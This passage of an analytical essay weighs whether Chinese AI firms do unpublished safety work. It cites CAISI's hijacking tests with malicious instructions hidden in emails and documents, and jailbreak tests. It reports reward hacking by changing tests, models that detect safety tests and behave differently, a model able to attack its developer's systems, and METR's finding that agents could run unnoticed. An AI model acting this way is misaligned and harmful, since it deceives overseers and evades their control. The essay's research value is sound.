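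Appealing to foreign markets is the weakest of these explanations. DeepSeek uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and a written policy might reassure a European customer. But ChinaTechNews warns that organisations covered by the EU's AI Act may still have to run their own tests, because DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish enough detail. A company mainly trying to win those customers would have a good reason to publish the missing results.

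DeepSeek had made a smaller disclosure before. Chow reports in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the company explained how it filtered its training data and warned about hallucinations and abuse. DeepSeek said it wanted to help people use its models, but Chow notes that Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry at the time. Helping users and responding to government oversight could both be motives for the new policy too.

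### What the cases mean for the four reasons

Of the possible reasons for keeping safety work private, these cases most weaken fear of governments, at least of the Chinese government. MiniMax reported that its model could attack the company's own systems, and within a week the state-run Global Times presented the disclosure as part of a responsible trend. Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the newspaper that the new restrictions highlighted "the transparency and responsibility of Chinese companies". This coverage gives managers less reason to think that Beijing will punish any mention of danger. Officials may still react differently to a report that a model deceives its developers, since a company can't answer that by announcing better defences against hackers.

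It is less clear how US policy affects the decision to disclose. Zhipu had been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so it had less to lose in Washington than companies that weren't on the list. When GLM-5.3 launched, Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones. Another company could reasonably worry that its own warning would strengthen the case for such rules.

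These cases show that confidentiality can explain only some of the secrecy. Zhipu published how many flaws its models had found and how many were serious, and MiniMax outlined its model's attacks, so Chinese rules evidently allow that much disclosure. DeepSeek's internal analyses might contain unrepaired flaws or attack code that it has to withhold, but it could still publish a short summary of its safety margin.

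The censorship argument is limited too, because companies could make the new disclosures without publishing their keyword lists or annotator instructions. Harmful manipulation could be a more awkward subject for DeepSeek, because testing whether a model can influence people on a large scale could easily involve propaganda or unrest, the subjects that worry China's security officials most.

The competition argument still mostly holds. Zhipu and MiniMax mostly disclosed their models' hacking skills, which are also a selling point. DeepSeek accepted a possible commercial cost by committing to withhold some weights, but its relative tiers reduce that cost.

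## Do these reasons make hidden safety work plausible?

The reasons for secrecy make hidden safety work plausible, but they are not evidence that it exists. If a company has a good reason to keep its safety work private, its silence is only weak evidence that it does none. Its silence is not evidence of hidden work either, because companies that do no safety work are also silent.

### What silence does to the odds

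Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a probability in response to new evidence. To apply it here, suppose we start with even odds that a company does substantial frontier-safety work, and that a company without such work publishes nothing because it has no results. The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrative.

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 do substantial safety work and 100 do none. The 100 that do none have nothing to publish, so they are all silent. If 20% of the companies that do the work are also silent, there are 120 silent companies, and 20 of them (about 17%) do substantial work. If strong reasons for secrecy raise that 20% to 90%, there are 190 silent companies, and 90 of them (about 47%) do substantial work.

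In general, if *p* is the starting estimate and *s* is the chance that a company with substantial work stays silent, the estimate after silence is:

*ps* ÷ (*ps* + 1 − *p*)

| Chance that a company with the work stays silent | Estimate after silence, starting from 50% | Estimate after silence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 47% | 18% |
| 100% | 50% | 20% |

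Even if every company that did safety work kept it secret, a company's silence would leave the estimated probability of such work unchanged. Someone who starts with an estimate of 20% can't raise it to 50% by finding better reasons for secrecy.

The assumption that companies without substantial safety work publish nothing is reasonable for SemiAnalysis's figures, because SemiAnalysis counted only results for a specific model, which a company can't produce without running some tests. The assumption isn't quite true in general. A company without substantial work could publish a vague statement to look responsible while a company with a serious programme kept quiet, and silence would then be slight evidence of hidden work.

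We can infer that a company ran no safety tests from its not reporting any only if a company that ran them would almost certainly say so. DeepSeek reportedly ran some without disclosing them. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, for example, concludes too much when it cites DeepSeek's lack of documented safety tests as evidence that Chinese companies don't look for dangerous capabilities.

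A company's absence from a list of safety commitments can also have a mundane explanation. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that DeepSeek was conspicuously missing from a second round of Chinese safety commitments. A reader objected in the comments that the "second round" was a plan for future tasks, which companies hadn't signed yet. If the reader was right, DeepSeek's absence wasn't evidence of its attitude to safety.

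Hundreds of silent releases are probably only somewhat stronger evidence against hidden work than one. If a company with hidden work decided separately at each release whether to mention it, with a 90% chance of silence, it would stay silent through ten releases only about 35% of the time, and the estimated chance of hidden work would fall from 50% to 26%. But a company with a policy of secrecy would be silent about all ten for the same reason, so the last nine would add almost nothing. The truth is probably closer to the second case, although a longer silence still adds some evidence because managers, rules and competitors change over five years.

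### Less public reward, less work

So far the starting estimate has stayed fixed, but a reason for secrecy can also lower it. Companies do safety work partly for what other people will think of it. A good result may win customers, and a good paper helps its authors' careers. If the company can't publish, or nobody outside the company cares, managers have less reason to pay for the work.

Suppose a company that does safety work has a 20% chance of staying silent about it, and a strong disincentive to publish raises that chance to 90%. Suppose the disincentive also lowers our starting estimate that the company does such work from 50% to 30%. After silence, the estimate is about 28%, compared with 17% without the disincentive. If the starting estimate drops to 10% instead, the estimate after silence is only 9%. When the starting estimate falls below about 18%, the disincentive makes hidden work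 less likely overall, even though it explains the silence well.

Most of the key Chinese safety research groups that EconoTimes describes are at universities, where people build careers by publishing. This supports the idea that public reward matters, but only weakly, since universities do a lot of research on every subject.

Some reasons for keeping safety work private discourage the work itself more than others do. A company barred from publishing an unrepaired software flaw still benefits from knowing about it, and one that hides its alignment data to avoid exposing its censorship training still benefits from having that data. But if customers don't care about safety, a company has less reason to test its models or publish the results. This weakens the case for hidden work, because competition explains the missing test results better than law or censorship does.

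### The case that companies do less

The simplest rival explanation is that Chinese companies do less frontier-safety work. No binding Chinese rule requires it, and the state had done little to create demand for it. According to Elmgren and colleagues, China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes had no dedicated staff or budget in October 2025.

Chinese companies are short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, and that American export controls on chipmaking equipment raise China's cost of producing its own chips at scale. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that such controls, immature Chinese chip systems and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind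 their competitors.

But basic frontier tests don't need much computing power. One of the hacking benchmarks that CAISI ran on GLM-5.2 has 285 challenges, and running them takes very little computing power compared with training a model. Astral Codex Ten reports that people at AI companies said most of the burden of safety testing would come from complexity and personnel. Skilled staff may therefore be scarcer than computing power. An engineer who can build a good hacking test can also build practice tasks that improve a model's hacking scores, and a company in a hurry will usually prefer the practice tasks.

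At least some of the people involved feel this hurry. In a blog post that caused a stir in September 2026, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu argued that slacking off or sabotaging a training run would be pointless because other companies' models would improve anyway, Zhang reports. A manager could use the same argument against delaying a release for tests. But Liu specialises in the low-level code that runs models on chips and doesn't work on safety, and we can't tell from one engineer's post how DeepSeek schedules its evaluations.

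Chinese companies may also expect others to do the difficult safety research for them. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who says that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers that "can piggyback on" American companies' work on the hard problems of alignment and security.

This is one expert's summary of what many companies think, but it makes commercial sense. A company can copy published methods for training refusals and download testing software. It can also reason that a model only as capable as an American one released months earlier is unlikely to cause a new kind of disaster. For example, CAISI judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February.

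Chinese AI companies can't piggyback on other companies' safety work for everything. Moonshot can't use a test of Claude to learn what information about pathogens Kimi can provide. Anthropic can monitor how people use its closed model and block users, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this for downloaded copies. For loss of control, there may be no finished solution to copy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that existential safety was the industry's weakest category in the Future of Life Institute's index.

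Different expectations about AI could reduce the work further. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans judge each development by whether it brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer, while China's political leaders do not. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson also quotes, writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to arrive through robots and contact with the physical world. A company that expected this would have less reason to check whether its language model could improve itself. Chorzempa, however, thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe.

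### The best case for hidden work

Some safety work benefits a company even if nobody outside hears of it, and the clearest example is protecting its own systems. MiniMax strengthened its defences after finding that M4 could attack its systems, and it would have needed to do this whether or not it told anyone. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot would have needed to measure those capabilities to know that the reduction had worked.

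Better products are another private benefit. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking in its agents. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by changing the tests that check its code. Customers don't want a coding agent that does this, so DeepSeek has a commercial reason to study it. The research is also relevant to whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. Product teams may therefore do some alignment work without calling it safety.

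Liability gives companies a reason to keep records. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm its product causes only if the provider was at fault. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to users. A company could use records of careful testing to show that it wasn't at fault, and could keep them private until someone sued.

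The incentive is limited because a file showing that the company knew of a danger and ignored it would help the other side. The opinion is also too recent to have prompted much testing of the 857 models in the SemiAnalysis count.

Companies may also prepare for regulation before it arrives. Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI. In September, Concordia AI covered warnings from China's AI regulator about loss of control and biological risks. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, said in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that his organisation works directly with some leading AI laboratories and companies on safety frameworks and good practice. Outsiders could easily miss such work, but Tse's example was the framework written with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which isn't one of the nine companies.

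A company's public record can change quickly. According to Thorbecke, Tencent recently published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, with independent evaluations of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. Anyone judging Tencent only by its publications a month earlier would have underestimated what it was about to release. Tencent probably had some of the skill needed to produce the card before then, but outside evaluators supplied the frontier results, and a company can hire evaluators without having had a programme of its own.

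If companies had quietly run large safety programmes for years, we would expect those that become more open to publish some of their old results too. But the disclosures Thorbecke lists, from Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, all concern recent models. This is only weak evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, because companies may see little point in publishing tests of models that few people still use.

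### What tests of the models can show

Testing a company's models can provide evidence of hidden safety work that its silence can't. The best example is GLM-5.2's resistance to agent hijacking, on which Zhipu had reported no results. CAISI set up a simulated workspace, hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and tried 31 publicly known types of attack, none of which succeeded. When an automated system kept adapting its attacks to the model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

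Resistance like this could come partly from GLM-5.2 being generally more capable, but it would be surprising if nobody at Zhipu had worked on it. Suppose a company working seriously on hijacking produces a model this resistant 60% of the time, and a company that ignores the problem does so 20% of the time. If the estimated probability of serious work on hijacking was 47% after accounting for silence, it would then rise to 73%. That higher estimate is only weak evidence about work on pathogens.

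The results on misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2's refusals of openly malicious cyber questions mostly held up against the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, though far more than the American ones. But it did not refuse when CAISI had it build exploits without stating a malicious purpose.

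The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a worse result from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark with it.

The two assessments are compatible if GLM-5.2 mostly reacts to how a request sounds. Every Chinese company already has to train its models to refuse forbidden political questions, and teaching them to refuse blunt questions about an attack takes much the same training. Recognising danger in a technical task that sounds ordinary takes separate work, and the tests suggest that Zhipu had done little of it or had decided that refusing would annoy too many legitimate users.

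CAISI's comparison was also somewhat unfair to Zhipu. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it didn't test any filters Zhipu may have put around its online service. But it tested the American models' safeguards with their makers' filters switched on. Zhipu could therefore have done safety work on its service that CAISI's assessment missed, but that work would make no difference to people who download the model.

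Good results on safety tests also call for caution. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models could tell when they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the laboratory's measure of this awareness. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. A Chinese model trained on Claude's or GPT's answers might also copy some of their refusals, even if nobody at the company had worked on safety.

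Concordia AI has run comparable tests on many models over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes its first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025 and models from 15 developers worldwide. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 for their safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. On a test of honesty, which Concordia AI treats as an early warning sign for loss of control, just four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50.

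In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The trend includes American models too, so it doesn't show that Chinese companies in particular neglect loss of control. But we would expect this trend if developers put most of their effort into refusals, which are easier to train and easier for customers to notice.

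All these tests have a large blind spot. They can't detect a private evaluation unless someone acted on the results, because an evaluation alone doesn't change the model. Suppose Lanting, the invented start-up, spends three months testing whether its coding model can break into networks, finds that it can, and releases it anyway. The weights are the same as if Lanting had never run the tests. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, could measure how far the model got through its simulated networks, but would learn nothing about what Lanting knew beforehand.

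A bad result from outside testing is therefore only moderate evidence that a company did no hidden testing. Suppose companies that do substantial safety work still release a model with weak safeguards half the time, while other companies do so 90% of the time. One bad result would then lower the estimated chance that a company does substantial safety work from 47% to 33%. For users, it hardly matters whether the company ran no tests or ignored the results.

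Finding out what a developer knew requires access to the company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge. An outsider could not have reached that conclusion by downloading a model, because it depends partly on how well a company monitors its own agents.

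### How the answer differs by kind of work

The table gives starting estimates of how likely a typical company among the nine is to have done substantial safety work that it hasn't published. The estimates differ for content security, misuse safeguards and frontier-risk work. They are informed guesses and don't take the tests of the models into account.

| Kind of work | Starting estimate | Chance that a company doing it stays silent | Estimate after silence |
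|---|---|---|---|
| Content security | 95% | 90% | 94% |
| Misuse safeguards | 60% | 80% | 55% |
| Frontier-risk evaluation and alignment | 25% | 70% | 19% |

Hidden content-security work is close to certain. Silence barely changes the estimate because the law already requires the work.

Outside tests make hidden work on misuse safeguards seem more likely. GLM-5.2's refusals and its resistance to hijacking are hard to explain if Zhipu did nothing, and Concordia AI's trend suggests that developers in general are improving. But the tests also suggest that the work is shallow where it matters most. If a company trains its model to refuse crude requests for malware but lets it build exploits on request, it has done real safety work, but not enough to stop a competent attacker.

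The starting estimate is lowest for frontier-risk work because a company has the fewest private reasons to do it. Hacking is the exception. A company needs to protect its own servers and can sell the skill, so hidden cyber evaluations are considerably more likely than the 19% in the table. Tests for biological risks bring in no customers and protect none of the company's systems. Work on deception and loss of control falls between the two because some of it also makes agents more reliable. Companies also have weaker reasons to keep frontier-risk work secret, so their silence is stronger evidence that they aren't doing it.
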